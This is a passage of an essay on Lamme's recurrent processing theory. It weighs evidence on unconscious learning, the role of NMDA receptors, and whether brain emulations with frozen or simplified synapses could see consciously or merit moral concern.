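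Short-term synaptic changes might also store information for a few seconds while the neurons are quiet, which is called "activity-silent" storage. The review *Working Memory and Consciousness* describes a relevant experiment by Bergström and Eriksson. They hid pictures from volunteers with continuous flash suppression, in which changing patterns shown to one eye make an image shown to the other invisible. During delays of 5 to 15 seconds, a classifier could tell from activity in prefrontal and occipital cortex whether a picture had been present. They concluded that continuing activity, and not only silent synaptic change, had preserved the information.

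### Learning from stimuli people cannot see

Experiments on learning without awareness test Lamme's claim that learning requires consciousness. The best-known is *Perceptual learning without perception* (Watanabe et al., 2001), in which people did a demanding task at the center of a screen while dots moved in the background. So few of the dots moved in the same direction that people could not see what that direction was. After repeated exposure, they nevertheless became better at judging that direction when more of the dots shared it.

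Lamme cited this experiment in support of the argument, as a case of learning during inattention. That description leaves out that the direction was also too faint to see. The dots themselves were visible, however, and may well have evoked recurrent processing, so the experiment does not show that the brain can learn from the feedforward sweep alone.

Exposure alone may not be enough for this kind of learning. In *Is subliminal learning really passive?*, Seitz and Watanabe (2003) showed five people four directions of faint motion equally often. One direction always appeared with the target letters of the central task, and the others appeared with letters people were supposed to ignore. Only the direction paired with the targets became easier to identify. They suggest that recognizing a target acts as an internal reward, which releases transmitters such as dopamine and acetylcholine and strengthens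 the response to whatever else is on the screen.

Two other experiments support a role for reward. *Monetary Reward Modulates Task-Irrelevant Perceptual Learning for Invisible Stimuli* (Pascucci, Mastropasqua and Turatto, 2015) found that people learned more about invisible stimuli when the central task was worth more money. *It was nice not seeing you* (Jessup and O'Doherty, 2009) describes an experiment in which Seitz and colleagues paired stimuli with rewards while suppressing people's awareness of the stimuli, and people became better at telling those stimuli apart.

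A simple learning rule shows why this matters to Lamme's argument:

change in weight = η × sender's activity × receiver's activity × R

Here η is a learning rate and R is the strength of the reward signal. This is Hebb's rule multiplied by R, so if R is zero, the synapse between two neurons will not change, however long they are active together. If the visual cortex learned only in this way, many conscious percepts would not change any synapses. However, Seitz and Watanabe could not rule out passive learning over longer exposures, so the cortex may use both rules.

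Texture experiments are closer to the figure-ground displays behind RPT. Carmel and Carrasco (2013), in *Attention and Specificity in Unconscious Perceptual Learning*, trained people for seven sessions with textures hidden by continuous flash suppression. They got better at discriminating textures in both attended and unattended locations. Xiong, Zhang and Yu, in *Bottom-up and top-down influences at untrained conditions determine perceptual learning specificity*, used the same method and found that hidden exposure could help learning spread to conditions people had not practiced.

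These results are hard for Lamme to explain if flash suppression prevents recurrent processing. If suppression only weakens recurrent processing, he could say that enough survived to cause learning. But then there would be recurrent processing without any reported experience, and no inattention to explain the missing report.

Masking is a better test for RPT because Lamme already holds that it interrupts recurrent processing. *Visuospatial Sequence Learning without Seeing* reports that people learned a complex sequence of masked targets well enough to recognize it later. However, *Consciousness = learning?* (Meuwese, 2014) reports experiments by Lamme's own group in which EEG showed that people learned from textured figures they had not attended to, but not from masked figures they had looked for. Their performance improved only once they received feedback on their answers.

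Meuwese, Scholte and Lamme (2014), in *Latent Memory of Unattended Stimuli Reactivated by Practice*, repeated the comparison with fMRI. Thirteen women did a letter task while unmasked figures appeared around the letters, and none could pick out the figure afterwards. Twelve others looked for masked versions of the same figures and performed at chance. The next day, neither group showed the expected learning in brain activity or behavior. Both groups then practiced detecting figures with feedback. An hour later, the response to the familiar figure had increased in the inattention group but not in the masked group (p = .02 for the difference in learning).

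This is fairly weak support for Lamme. Neither group got better at seeing the familiar figure, and the researchers say they cannot conclude that perceptual learning occurred. The figure signal in the inattention group was supposed to show that recurrent processing had continued, but on the first day it was only marginal (p = .09). Reward could also explain the difference between the groups, because women in the inattention group could succeed at their letter task, while those who searched for masked figures could not. Training lasted about 40 minutes, whereas perceptual learning usually takes thousands of trials over many days. The researchers acknowledge that longer training might have taught the masked group too.

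The evidence is even more contradictory for learning which actions bring rewards. *Subliminal Instrumental Conditioning Demonstrated in the Human Brain* reports that people learned to respond to masked symbols that predicted gains or losses. Mastropasqua and Turatto (2015), in *Attention is necessary for subliminal instrumental conditioning*, found such learning only when people attended to the place where the unseen symbol appeared. They concluded that it requires attention but not awareness, whereas Meuwese concluded the opposite about perceptual learning.

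In *Awareness is required for autonomic performance monitoring in instrumental learning*, Skora, Livermore and colleagues (2022) tested awareness on every trial and measured heart rate, which normally slows more after an error. When people had seen the symbol, their heart rate did slow more after errors. When they had not, their heart rate response did not differ between gains and losses, which suggests that their brains had not learned what the symbols meant. Skora and colleagues also cite two experiments in which learning failed once researchers strictly controlled awareness.

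Poor tests of awareness can make conscious learning look unconscious. Shanks (2016), in *Regressive research*, criticizes selecting, after an experiment, the people or trials that showed no awareness. Someone who can identify a masked symbol 60 percent of the time would score 50 percent or less about one time in four on a test of 20 trials with two choices. They might then pass as unaware, even though their ability to identify the symbol would still help them on the learning task. Training can also improve people's ability to see masked stimuli, although *Evidence for unconscious priming using a Bayesian single-subject approach* concludes that this is hard to distinguish from better use of what they could already see.

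The evidence against Lamme's claim is stronger for simple visual features than for rewarded actions, but neither dispute shows which of the three readings is correct. If people do learn unconsciously, synaptic change is not sufficient for experience, though it could still be necessary.

Two studies also give some evidence against Lamme's 2015 thesis that learning makes a task less dependent on consciousness. Skora, Scott and Jocham, in *Stimulus awareness is necessary for both instrumental learning and instrumental responding*, found that people had to see a stimulus consciously to respond to it, even after they had learned its meaning. Höhmann, Jocham and Skora, in *Habitual control of instrumental behaviour requires conscious stimulus perception*, found the same for habits. Lamme's thesis concerns visual skills, though, and it doesn't claim that people can do a learned task without any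 consciousness.

### Seeing without learning

Cases in which people experience something but do not learn from it are a harder test for the constitutive and capacity readings. In 1953, surgeons removed much of the hippocampus on both sides of Henry Molaison's brain to treat epilepsy. He could still see and hold a conversation, but he forgot new events within minutes. Patients sedated with midazolam can answer questions during a medical procedure and remember none of it the next day.

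After surgery removed part of his hippocampus on both sides, Henry Molaison could form almost no lasting memories of events, yet he clearly saw the people he talked to. Forming a lasting memory of an event therefore isn't necessary for experiencing it. But over several days he also got better at tracing a star in a mirror, without remembering the practice, so other parts of his brain could evidently still change. His amnesia shows only that conscious seeing doesn't require the hippocampus to store each experience. Plasticity in visual cortex may still be necessary.

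Experiments with ketamine come closer to testing that. Meuwese reports that the drug prevented perceptual learning. If lasting plasticity were part of seeing, the drug should have stopped seeing too, but it only made feature integration worse. This favors the view that plasticity is a result of seeing, but it doesn't settle the question, because synapses may still have changed, but too little to affect performance. Volunteers who dreamed under a much larger dose of ketamine remembered their dreams, so even that dose must have left some capacity to form memories.

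### Cleeremans's radical plasticity thesis

The psychologist Axel Cleeremans (2011), in *The radical plasticity thesis*, argues that learning is essential to consciousness, but for a different reason. In his view, a brain becomes conscious by learning about its own representations and coming to value some of its states more than others. Neural activity is not conscious in itself, just as a thermostat is not aware of the temperature it responds to. The thermostat does not know that it responds and does not care whether the room is hot or cold.

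Cleeremans illustrates the idea with two artificial neural networks. The first learns to discriminate between stimuli. It may become very good at this, but its knowledge only affects its output. The second receives the first network's whole state as input and learns to make judgments about it, such as whether the first network's answer is likely to be correct. The pair then contains a representation of what the first network represents. Cleeremans doesn't claim that this is enough for consciousness, since the networks don't care about anything.

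Recurrent processing has a smaller role in Cleeremans's theory than in RPT. He treats it as one way to make a representation strong and stable, which a representation must be for awareness, though that is not sufficient. He also holds that knowledge stored in connection weights can never be conscious directly, because only patterns of activity can be. Learning is essential in his theory because of the representations it builds, so the theory does not support the reading of Lamme on which plasticity is part of conscious seeing.

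### An emulation with frozen weights

Suppose a modeler copies every synaptic weight from someone's brain at one moment and runs two emulations from that state. Both include AMPA and NMDA currents and short-term depression. One can also learn by changing its weights permanently, while the other's weights are frozen. Both then receive the same image of a textured square.

Because lasting changes take seconds to appear, the two emulations would behave almost identically during the first second. Any recurrent signals distinguishing the square from its background would appear at the same time and with the same strength in both. The table shows what each view implies about the frozen emulation, assuming emulations can be conscious.

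| View | Frozen emulation, first second | Frozen emulation, later days |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutive reading | Does not see | Does not see |
| Capacity reading | Does not see, although its activity matches that of the learning emulation | Does not see |
| Consequence reading | Sees | Sees, but forms no lasting memories |
| Cleeremans | Probably sees, using what the original brain learned | Probably still sees, but cannot learn about new states or acquire new values |

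The constitutive reading also has trouble with the learning emulation. The square has not yet changed any of its synapses, so the emulation should not see the square for some seconds either, and nor should a person. One could say that changes left over from earlier images count, but it is hard to see how those would make anyone conscious of this square.

On the capacity reading, only the learning emulation sees, although the two have the same activity. The modeler could make an emulation conscious or unconscious by switching its learning rule on or off, without changing anything it did in the first second. This is coherent, because consciousness might depend on what a system could do as well as on what it is doing. Lamme approvingly cites Giulio Tononi's theory, which defines consciousness as a capacity to integrate information and takes into account how many states a system could enter.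 But a network with frozen weights can also have the capacity to enter many states, so this is different from a capacity to change synapses.

Cleeremans's answer depends on how strictly one reads him. He writes that experience occurs in a system that "has learned" about its own representations, and the frozen emulation contains the results of such learning. But he also says that the brain continuously learns to redescribe its activity to itself, and that a system must have learned over its own development. A strict reading would exclude a frozen emulation. An emulation that kept learning might also fail the developmental condition, at least at first, because another system did the earlier learning.

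After the first minutes, the frozen emulation would clearly differ from the person it copied. It could recall the person's childhood, and it could follow a sentence while ongoing activity or short-term changes held the words. Once these faded, it would have no record of the conversation. It could not learn a new face or adjust to new glasses. Any wrongly copied weights would stay wrong, whereas a learning emulation might correct some of them through use. The frozen emulation would therefore fail as a brain emulation even if it saw consciously the whole time.

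Freezing short-term plasticity as well would cause differences much sooner. In the example above, a synapse that should have fallen to 31 percent of its strength within 100 milliseconds would stay at 100 percent. Feedback might be too strong and the loops might stay active too long. Even someone who accepted the consequence reading could then doubt whether the emulation saw normally, because its recurrent processing would be different.

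If the frozen emulation and the learning one both practiced the same texture task for a week, the learning one might develop fast connections that let it do the task without long recurrent exchanges. The frozen one would still have to use its recurrent loops every time. If Lamme's 2015 thesis is right and practice makes visual processing less conscious, the frozen emulation would remain more conscious of the textures than the learning one.

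## Does the theory require the receptor or only what it does?

An emulation with frozen weights could still have NMDA currents. Suppose a modeler removes those as well and gives every feedback connection a plain weight. Anyone who thinks RPT rules out conscious seeing in this emulation has to complete the short argument for modeling the receptors with a third premise:

1. Conscious seeing requires recurrent processing.
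2. In primate cortex, recurrent processing depends on NMDA receptors.
3. If a process depends on a mechanism in primate cortex, it depends on that mechanism, or a model of it, wherever it occurs.
4. Therefore an emulation that sees consciously needs NMDA receptors, or a model of them.

The third premise is false as a general claim. Human blood carries oxygen with hemoglobin, and a person whose hemoglobin stopped working would die within minutes. Octopus blood carries oxygen with hemocyanin, an unrelated protein that contains copper. So people depend on hemoglobin to transport oxygen, even though it isn't part of what defines oxygen transport.

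Some things are defined partly by their mechanism. Sickle cell disease is a disorder of hemoglobin, so an octopus, which carries oxygen with hemocyanin instead, can't have it, whatever its symptoms. Anyone arguing that conscious seeing requires the NMDA receptor itself would have to show that it is more like sickle cell disease in this respect than like oxygen transport. Blocking the receptor can't show this, because a drug that disabled a person's hemoglobin would stop oxygen transport too, even though oxygen transport doesn't require hemoglobin.

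The phrase "or a model of them" is also ambiguous. If the receptor molecule itself matters, a model of it can't replace it, just as a model of hemoglobin can't help someone who needs blood. If only the receptor's effects matter, a model of the receptor is one way to produce them, and the emulation needs it only if nothing simpler works. The comparison of model synapses suggested that something simpler might often work.

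The second premise is also too strong, since attention still raised firing in monkey V1 under an NMDA blocker. Even where such drugs change recurrent signals, they may be influencing a process that would continue without the receptor.

### Does conscious seeing require recurrent processing?

Much of the evidence for the first premise shows only that recurrent signals tend to accompany seeing, not that they produce it. In *Causal manipulation of feed-forward and recurrent processing differentially affects measures of consciousness*, Allen, Viola and colleagues (2020) tried to disrupt the feedforward sweep and the later recurrent phase separately using transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), in which a coil held against the head sends a brief magnetic pulse into the cortex.

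Fifty volunteers watched a patch of flickering noise. On half of the trials, an arrow appeared in it for 20 milliseconds. After each trial, the volunteers said whether they had seen the arrow, whether they had seen anything at all, and which way the arrow pointed, guessing if necessary. The measure of unconscious vision was correct guesses about arrows they said they had not seen.

Every trial included a TMS pulse 110 milliseconds after the image, a delay at which TMS had suppressed awareness in earlier experiments. On most trials the researchers added a second pulse, either early (at 30 or 70 milliseconds) or late (at 150 or 190). In control sessions they turned the coil so that little of the magnetic field entered the head. If the feedforward sweep is unconscious and the feedback loops are conscious, the late pulses should have impaired conscious detection the most.

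| Measure | Effect of the second pulse | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Conscious detection (hit rate minus false alarm rate) | Early pulses reduced it by 0.06 more than late ones | Strong (p < .001) |
| Guesses about "unseen" arrows | Early pulses reduced accuracy by 3 percentage points more than late ones | Weak overall (p = .06), but strong for 30 against 190 ms (8 points, p < .001) |
| Tendency to report an arrow, whether or not there was one | Late pulses raised it more than early ones | Weak and exploratory (p = .04) |
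| Reporting the arrow but getting its direction wrong | No clear difference | p = .74 |

The effect on guesses fits RPT, but the researchers had used the theory to predict the opposite effect on conscious detection. They suggest that early activity supports perception, while later recurrent activity has more to do with the decision to report.

A defender of RPT could reply that the loops get their content from the sweep, so disrupting the sweep leaves them nothing to process. Allen and colleagues anticipate this reply and answer that it is hard to maintain a distinction between activity that enables conscious seeing and activity that constitutes it. The distinction may be hard to apply to the phases of a brain response, but we can hardly do without it. Closing the eyes disrupts seeing far more than a magnetic pulse does, yet open eyes only enable conscious seeing. The same distinction applies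 to the receptor, whose role in a brain differs from its role in the theory.

The design also made a late effect harder to find. The pulse at 110 milliseconds had already disturbed recurrent processing in every condition, so a late pulse may have had little left to disrupt, whereas an early pulse interfered with activity that was still intact. The researchers acknowledge that this makes their comparison only relative.

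Their results therefore count against a simple division into an unconscious sweep and conscious loops, but not against the claim that loops are necessary. Testing that claim would require blocking feedback while sparing the sweep. In Mudrik and colleagues, Lamme accepts that conscious experience without recurrent interactions would be a big challenge to RPT, and he suggests using drugs or optogenetics to look for such cases. RPT would also be challenged if the late signals were not feedback. They could instead come from slow arousal pathways from below the cortex or from parallel feedforward streams that run at different speeds. Lamme cites lesion experiments in monkeys as evidence that the signals RPT is based on come from feedback.

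### The case for any organized recurrence

If the first premise is true, the most permissive answer to the receptor question is that any system sees if its loops organize what it receives into a scene. Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues took roughly this approach in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which turned several theories of consciousness into a list of properties to look for in AI systems. They drew two from RPT. One is that the system's input modules use algorithmic recurrence, meaning that they repeatedly apply the same operation to its earlier results. The other is that these modules generate organized, integrated perceptual representations. Neither property involves a receptor, a decay time or a voltage. A shorter version, *Identifying Indicators of Consciousness in AI Systems* (2025), takes the same approach.

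The view that the theory requires only what the receptor does fits Lamme's argument that local loops matter because they organize a scene. If that is why recurrence explains conscious vision, a program whose loops organize a scene in the same way has everything included in the explanation. NMDA receptors would be how the brain does this, as hemoglobin is how our blood carries oxygen.

Butlin, Long and colleagues adopt computational functionalism, the view that running the right computation is enough for consciousness, as a working hypothesis. Someone who rejects this view could accept both properties as good signs of consciousness in brains but deny that they are much evidence of consciousness in a computer.

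The answer also admits some unlikely candidates for consciousness. Two neurons that excite each other form a loop, and Lamme acknowledges that the spinal cord contains recurrent interactions too. He calls this the "missing ingredient" problem, and *Challenges for theories of consciousness* (2018) discusses it alongside panpsychism, the view that consciousness is present almost everywhere. Requiring organization excludes the pair of neurons but may not exclude much else. A small program with two layers and feedback between them can separate a textured square from its background. A defender of this answer must either accept that the program sees the square or say how much more organization is necessary.

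*Mapping Neural Theories of Consciousness onto the Common Model of Cognition* (Rosenbloom, Laird and colleagues, 2025) shows what can follow from treating recurrence alone as enough for experience. The Common Model is an abstract description of a humanlike mind as a set of modules for memory, perception and action. Rosenbloom and colleagues take RPT to imply that feedback inside a module produces experience. They therefore expect no experience in the module for skills, which runs only forward. They do expect it in the module for facts, which processes information in all directions, although nothing in that module could be reported directly. A store of facts is a strange place to find visual experience or anything like it. The mapping leaves out the cellular level entirely, and the paper sets aside one theory of consciousness because it concerns dendrites.

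*The Unfolding Argument* (Doerig, Schurger and Herzog, 2018) raises a different difficulty, that recurrence may not be essential to any function. Suppose a program updates a recurrent network of a million model neurons every millisecond. A programmer could make 300 copies of the network, one for each of the next 300 milliseconds, and have each copy pass its results to the next. This "unfolded" network would send signals only forward but produce the same final output. The loops are therefore unnecessary if consciousness depends on what a system does with its input, but if it depends on the loops themselves, no test of behavior could tell the conscious network from the unfolded one.

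Algorithmic recurrence avoids part of this problem, because the unfolded network still applies the same operation repeatedly. But that network has no unit that fires and then changes its firing when signals return from higher areas, which is what Lamme recorded in monkeys. An ordinary emulation does have such units, even if its synapses have only plain weights, because the number that represents a V1 neuron's voltage changes when signals return from a model of a higher area. The unfolding argument is therefore more a problem for RPT itself than for the claim that emulations can satisfy it.

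### The case for the right dynamics

A stricter answer is that the loops must also behave as they do in the brain. Their signals must last long enough to combine information from across the image, and the loops must amplify activity that the image supports instead of creating activity at random. Anything that produces this behavior would be enough, including an equation.

In a 2006 list of open questions, Lamme asked whether prolonged activity in high-level neurons could sustain experience without any recurrence. Recurrent interactions always go along with such activity, and how long face-selective cells stay active correlates strongly with how visible a masked face is. Interrupting feedback to V1 with TMS while recording from face-selective cells would test whether recurrence is needed. If the face remained visible as long as those cells kept firing, the duration of activity would matter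 more than recurrence, and a slow receptor within one area might be enough to sustain that activity.

For a program, "slow" should probably mean slow relative to its other processes, rather than slow in seconds. If an emulation runs at a hundredth of real speed, an NMDA current that should last 100 milliseconds lasts 10 seconds. All the other processes slow down equally, so it would be odd if the emulation lost consciousness as a result. With the decay times used earlier, the NMDA current lasts about 50 times as long as the AMPA current at any speed.

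The requirement that local activity gate the feedback is harder to defend. Gating would help keep perception faithful to the image, but it may not explain why we see at all, since people also see things in dreams, when the eyes supply almost nothing. Perhaps feedback in a dream amplifies activity that began inside the brain, but either way, experience does not require the image on the retina to depolarize the neurons first.

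These dynamics also do not solve the problem of the missing ingredient. In the lamprey, a jawless fish, networks of spinal neurons with NMDA receptors help generate the swimming rhythm, even after experimenters separate the spinal cord from the brain. These networks have loops with slow, voltage-dependent currents, and few people think they are conscious. The right dynamics could be necessary for conscious seeing, but they are not sufficient unless they also organize a scene.

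There is also a dispute about whether a digital computer has the dynamics or only calculates them. Mudrik and colleagues note that functionalism is broader than computational functionalism, because one can hold that consciousness depends on what a system does and still deny that this is a computation. Some versions of predictive processing, another theory they discuss, take this position and describe the brain with differential equations. On such a view, an electronic circuit whose voltages physically rose and decayed like synaptic currents might qualify, while an ordinary computer that solved the same equations step by step might not. If so, the receptor would still be replaceable, but most proposed emulations would be ruled out because they would run on ordinary computers.

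### The case for the biological mechanism

Every system we know to be conscious is alive and made of cells. The philosopher Ned Block builds on this in *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* (2025), distinguishing the computational roles that brain processes play from the biological mechanisms that fill those roles. The two always occur together in brains, so ordinary neuroscience can't show which one consciousness depends on. AI systems are better candidates for consciousness if roles matter most, while simple animals are better candidates if mechanisms matter most, because these animals share our biology even where they lack our more complicated computations.

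NMDA antagonists are a good example of Block's problem because they interfere with the receptor and its functions at the same time. The argument would apply equally to other ion channels or to the way neurons combine electrical and chemical signals.

Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, argues in *Conscious Artificial Intelligence and Biological Naturalism* (2025) that computers are designed to separate software from hardware, but brains have no clean line between what they do and what they are made of. A simulated storm does not make anything wet, and Seth sees no reason to expect a simulated brain to be conscious unless consciousness is a kind of computation. He thinks it may depend instead on being alive, including the continual work an organism does to maintain itself. In Mudrik and colleagues, he calls this idea "intriguing but as yet untestable".

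Jaan Aru, Matthew Larkum and Mac Shine take a similar but more cautious position in *The Feasibility of Artificial Consciousness Through the Lens of Neuroscience* (2023). They argue that large language models lack the rich sensory contact with the world that animals have, as well as features of the circuits between thalamus and cortex that neuroscientists have linked to consciousness. These objections have less force against an emulation, which would copy those circuits and could have a simulated body. They also suggest that consciousness may depend on the complex organization of living things, down to processes inside cells, and this objection applies to emulations too.

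Hans Flohr's theory gives the NMDA receptor a central place in consciousness, but it supports the answer about dynamics better than the answer about biology. In his account, the receptor speeds the formation of neural assemblies, and nothing in that role obviously requires a protein. A program that formed the same assemblies at the same rate would seem to meet his condition.

The biological answer gives no reason to add receptor equations to an emulation, because it implies that the emulation would be unconscious with or without them. Block and Seth would therefore accept "NMDA receptors, or something else biological" in the conclusion far more readily than "a model of them". Their position is hard to refute but hard to support with evidence, because every known case of consciousness has both the biology and the functions.

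### What Lamme is committed to

Lamme wrote in 2006 that we "could even define consciousness as recurrent processing". Such a scientific definition could overrule appearances, as when biologists classify dolphins as mammals or chemists classify sodium as a metal. The comparison is less helpful for deciding whether a program could be conscious, because sodium is defined by its atoms and a simulation contains none of them. If consciousness is also defined by what it is made of, a program can't have it. But Lamme's definition specifies an interaction between parts and leaves open whether the parts must be neurons.

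In the same paper, Lamme hoped for "an understanding of consciousness at the cellular or molecular level" and mentioned receptor types as a way to get there. This need not tie consciousness to a particular molecule. We also understand oxygen transport at the molecular level, yet octopuses transport oxygen without hemoglobin, the molecule we use. Lamme also does not insist on the definition itself, adding, "It is the approach that I advocate."

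In their summary of RPT, Mudrik and colleagues classify the theory as functionalist and write that its functions "happen to be mediated by recurrent interactions in most brains". If recurrence is only how most brains happen to carry out these functions, a particular receptor can hardly be essential. The paper also allows that animals as distant as insects could share the basic mechanisms of experience. Insects have NMDA receptors, but most fast excitation in their brains relies on acetylcholine instead of glutamate, so a theory that might apply to them can't depend on every detail of a primate synapse.

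However, one phrase in a table does not settle what the theory implies, and the 2006 definition does not fit that phrase well. A system that organized scenes without recurrent processing would be unconscious if consciousness is recurrent processing by definition, but it might be conscious if consciousness is the organizing function. An emulation with recurrent loops satisfies both versions as long as the definition allows model neurons.

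How much synaptic detail the theory requires has received less attention than how far feedback must reach. Lamme once held that consciousness required feedback to reach V1, but he no longer does. Mudrik and Melloni ask whether loops between V1 and V2 are enough or whether they must include the whole visual system. In *Consciousness as Inference in Time*, Melloni had earlier examined the spatial scale of integration in Lamme's proposal. Answering these questions would not determine how much detail a model needs at each synapse.

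One common formulation of RPT makes this question easy to miss. Kozuch's *A new low* describes the theory as holding that local loops are necessary and sufficient for visual consciousness "if certain background conditions obtain". In an awake person, these conditions could include working NMDA receptors, along with a blood supply and signals from the brainstem. Hardly anyone would object to an emulation only because it has no blood supply, but the theory does not specify which background conditions a program may omit.

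Defining consciousness as recurrence also makes it difficult to find out whether recurrence is sufficient for experience. *Concepts of visual consciousness and their measurement* objects that if recurrent processing is itself the evidence for experience, no independent evidence could show that it is sufficient. The problem is worse for emulations, because a modeler can confirm that an emulation has recurrent processing by reading its code, but this is no evidence about whether such processing is conscious in a program.

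### Can function be so detailed that few substitutes remain?

Functionalists usually believe in multiple realizability, the idea that very different materials could support the same mental state. In *Multiple Realizability and the Spirit of Functionalism* (2022), the philosopher Rosa Cao questions how far this extends. Many devices can do a loosely described job, such as catching mice, but fewer fit as the description becomes more detailed. Cao argues that what neurons do is so detailed and so closely tied to their physical makeup that a functionalist who takes neuroscience seriously should expect few other materials to be able to do it.

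A replacement for the NMDA receptor might have to match its voltage dependence, slow decay and calcium entry. The receptor also needs glycine or D-serine, in addition to glutamate, before it will open, and zinc and acidity reduce its current. A device that did all this inside a living synapse might closely resemble an NMDA receptor.

Cao's argument is stronger against replacing parts of a living brain than against an emulation. An artificial receptor in a real synapse would have to interact with real glutamate and calcium. In a program, the surrounding synapse is simulated too, so the model receptor only has to exchange the right numbers with the rest of the model. Unless the physical interactions themselves can be shown to matter, the argument gives modelers a reason to add equations to the model.

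A functionalist can also ask which of the receptor's functions matter to seeing. In a loose sense, its functions include everything from passing current to how it moves in the membrane and how the cell breaks it down. Some of these presumably make no difference to whether a person sees a textured square. The ketamine and memantine studies suggest that vision tolerates at least moderate changes in NMDA current. If a detail could vary without changing how the visual system organizes a scene, RPT gives no reason to preserve it.

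This reply works only if experience depends on how the system organizes the scene, which Block and Seth would not accept. It also leaves open how many details are dispensable. But it turns a question about materials into one that modelers can partly investigate, by removing details one at a time and measuring whether the loops still perform the same function.

### The moral status of an emulation without receptor detail

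Because we may not know whether an emulation is conscious, Anders Sandberg proposes in *Ethics of Brain Emulations* (2014) that we assume it could have the same mental properties as the original brain and treat it accordingly. On this view, an emulated mouse should get the protection we would give a real one. Some of this protection would be easy to provide, because a researcher could switch off simulated pain without the side effects of a drug.

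The three answers disagree about when this caution is necessary:

| What conscious seeing requires | Emulation with plain weights | Emulation with NMDA equations |
|---|---|---|
| Any organized recurrence | Sees, if its loops organize the scene | Sees |
| The right dynamics | Sees only if the network reproduces them in another way | Sees, if calculated dynamics count |
| The biological mechanism | Does not see | Does not see |

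Blind people have the same moral status as everyone else, and an emulation that could not see might still suffer. RPT is mainly a theory of vision, so it bears on suffering only if something similar holds for pain and emotion. If it does, simplifying the synapses throughout a brain may change what the emulation can feel as well as what it can see.

If any organized recurrence is enough for consciousness, a laboratory that replaced receptor detail with plain weights to save computing power could still create a being that suffers, and might create many because each would need so little. A laboratory that believes the dynamics matter might leave out the slow currents on purpose, hoping to study behavior without creating anyone who could be harmed. This would be risky, since feedback loops can sometimes produce slow activity without slow synapses.

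Caution has the opposite implication for people who want to continue their lives as emulations. If a scan destroys the brain and an emulation with only plain weights is not conscious, the person has died and left behind a program that talks like them. Someone deciding whether to be scanned should therefore worry that the model has too little detail for consciousness, while someone deciding how to treat the finished emulation should worry that it has enough. Both can be reasonable, because wrongly assuming that the emulation is conscious would mean death for the first person and perhaps only some inconvenience for the second.

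If Seth is right, no amount of receptor detail would make the scan safe. An emulated mouse would need no painkillers, and experiments on it could spare real mice. But if his view is wrong, a laboratory that relied on it could cause suffering on a very large scale, because it could copy the same emulation thousands of times.

Missing detail might also leave an emulation conscious but disturbed. Sandberg warns that early emulations are likely to have flaws and could suffer from them. In Susin and Destexhe's simulation, weakening the NMDA currents made the network more active, and people given ketamine, which blocks NMDA receptors, can become confused or have strange and frightening experiences. An emulation with badly modeled receptors might be permanently in a similar state and unable to describe what was wrong.

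## Measuring and simulating receptor detail in brain emulations

To model the receptors correctly, a laboratory would have to find out which ones each synapse has, and then afford to simulate them. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap that grew out of a workshop in Oxford, sorted possible emulations into eleven levels of detail. Level 1 has only high-level modules like those of classic AI, and level 11 goes down to quantum interactions between molecules. Each level keeps what the coarser ones represent and adds to it. Applied to an NMDA synapse, the middle of the scheme looks like this:

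| Level | What the model adds | What it could include at an NMDA synapse |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Spiking neural network | Firing of single neurons, changing synaptic states | A weight, a slow decay, short-term depression |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Ion channels, currents and voltages in separate compartments of the cell | AMPA and NMDA currents, magnesium block, calcium entry |
| 6. Metabolome | Concentrations of transmitters and other small molecules | Glutamate and glycine around the receptors |
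| 7. Proteome | Concentrations of proteins, activity of genes | Changes in the number of receptors |
| 8. States of protein complexes | How proteins are assembled | The subunits in each receptor |

Full receptor kinetics first appear at level 5, because the NMDA receptor is an ion channel whose current depends on the local voltage. But the boundary is loose, since Susin and Destexhe's ketamine simulation included voltage-dependent NMDA currents in neurons without dendrites, which otherwise belong at level 4. A level 5 model can also represent the NR2A and NR2B subunits as two kinds of channel with different decay times. Only simulating how a cell replaces one subunit with the other would require level 7 or 8.

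Plasticity spans several levels of emulation detail. Short-term depression and facilitation belong at level 4 and usually add one to three variables per synapse. Level 4 can also include simple learning rules, which need little more than a weight and the recent firing of two cells. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that plain weights were very likely too simple, and that a handful of variables per synapse would cover most known forms of plasticity. They left open whether an emulation must also model the chemistry behind these changes. That chemistry involves about 200 kinds of molecule, many of which may be redundant ways of doing a few jobs, and long-lasting changes also involve gene activity.

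In an informal poll at the workshop, most participants expected an emulation to need something between levels 4 and 6. Two were more optimistic about coarser models, and two others thought some elements of levels 8 and 9 might be necessary, at least in early emulations. The group was small, and its members were guessing what would reproduce a brain's activity and behavior. The roadmap deliberately set aside whether an emulation would be conscious.

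The guess depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. Someone who emulates an old computer can track its bits and ignore the currents in its circuits, because the details of the currents don't affect the bits. The brain might have a similar cut-off at the synapse, where a simple model of the chemistry's effects on signals and synaptic strength could replace a model of the chemistry itself. Sandberg and Bostrom suggested testing this by running small emulations at several levels of detail and comparing the results. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) still lists the necessary level of detail as an unresolved question.

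### What brain maps show about receptors

Nearly all maps of brains at the level of single synapses come from electron microscopy (EM). Technicians preserve the brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometers thick and image each slice. Software traces the neurons from slice to slice to produce a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. Complete connectomes exist for a small worm and the fruit fly. The largest published map for mammals covers a cubic millimeter of mouse visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses.

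EM shows that a synapse exists and how big it is, but reveals very little about its receptors, though size gives some indication of their number. Glutamate receptors sit in the postsynaptic density, a dense patch of protein on the receiving side, and a bigger patch has room for more of them. Zanichelli and colleagues single out an experiment by Holler and colleagues (2021), who measured the strength of connections in slices of mouse cortex, then imaged the same synapses with EM and found that size reliably predicted strength.

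Researchers can measure receptors directly by using antibodies to attach tiny gold particles to them, then counting the particles. *Layer-specific distribution and expression pattern of AMPA- and NMDA-type glutamate receptors* found that, in the touch-sensitive cortex of adult rats, a synapse's area explained 73 to 86 percent of the variation in AMPA labels and about 78 to 80 percent of the variation in NMDA labels. *Synaptic and cellular changes induced by the schizophrenia susceptibility gene G72* found a much weaker relationship in mice, some of which carried a gene linked to schizophrenia. Across 341 synapses, the rank correlation between area and NMDA labels was only 0.39, and a synapse with 33 percent more area had about 22 percent more receptors. Antibodies attach to only some of the receptors, so chance must account for part of the scatter in both studies.

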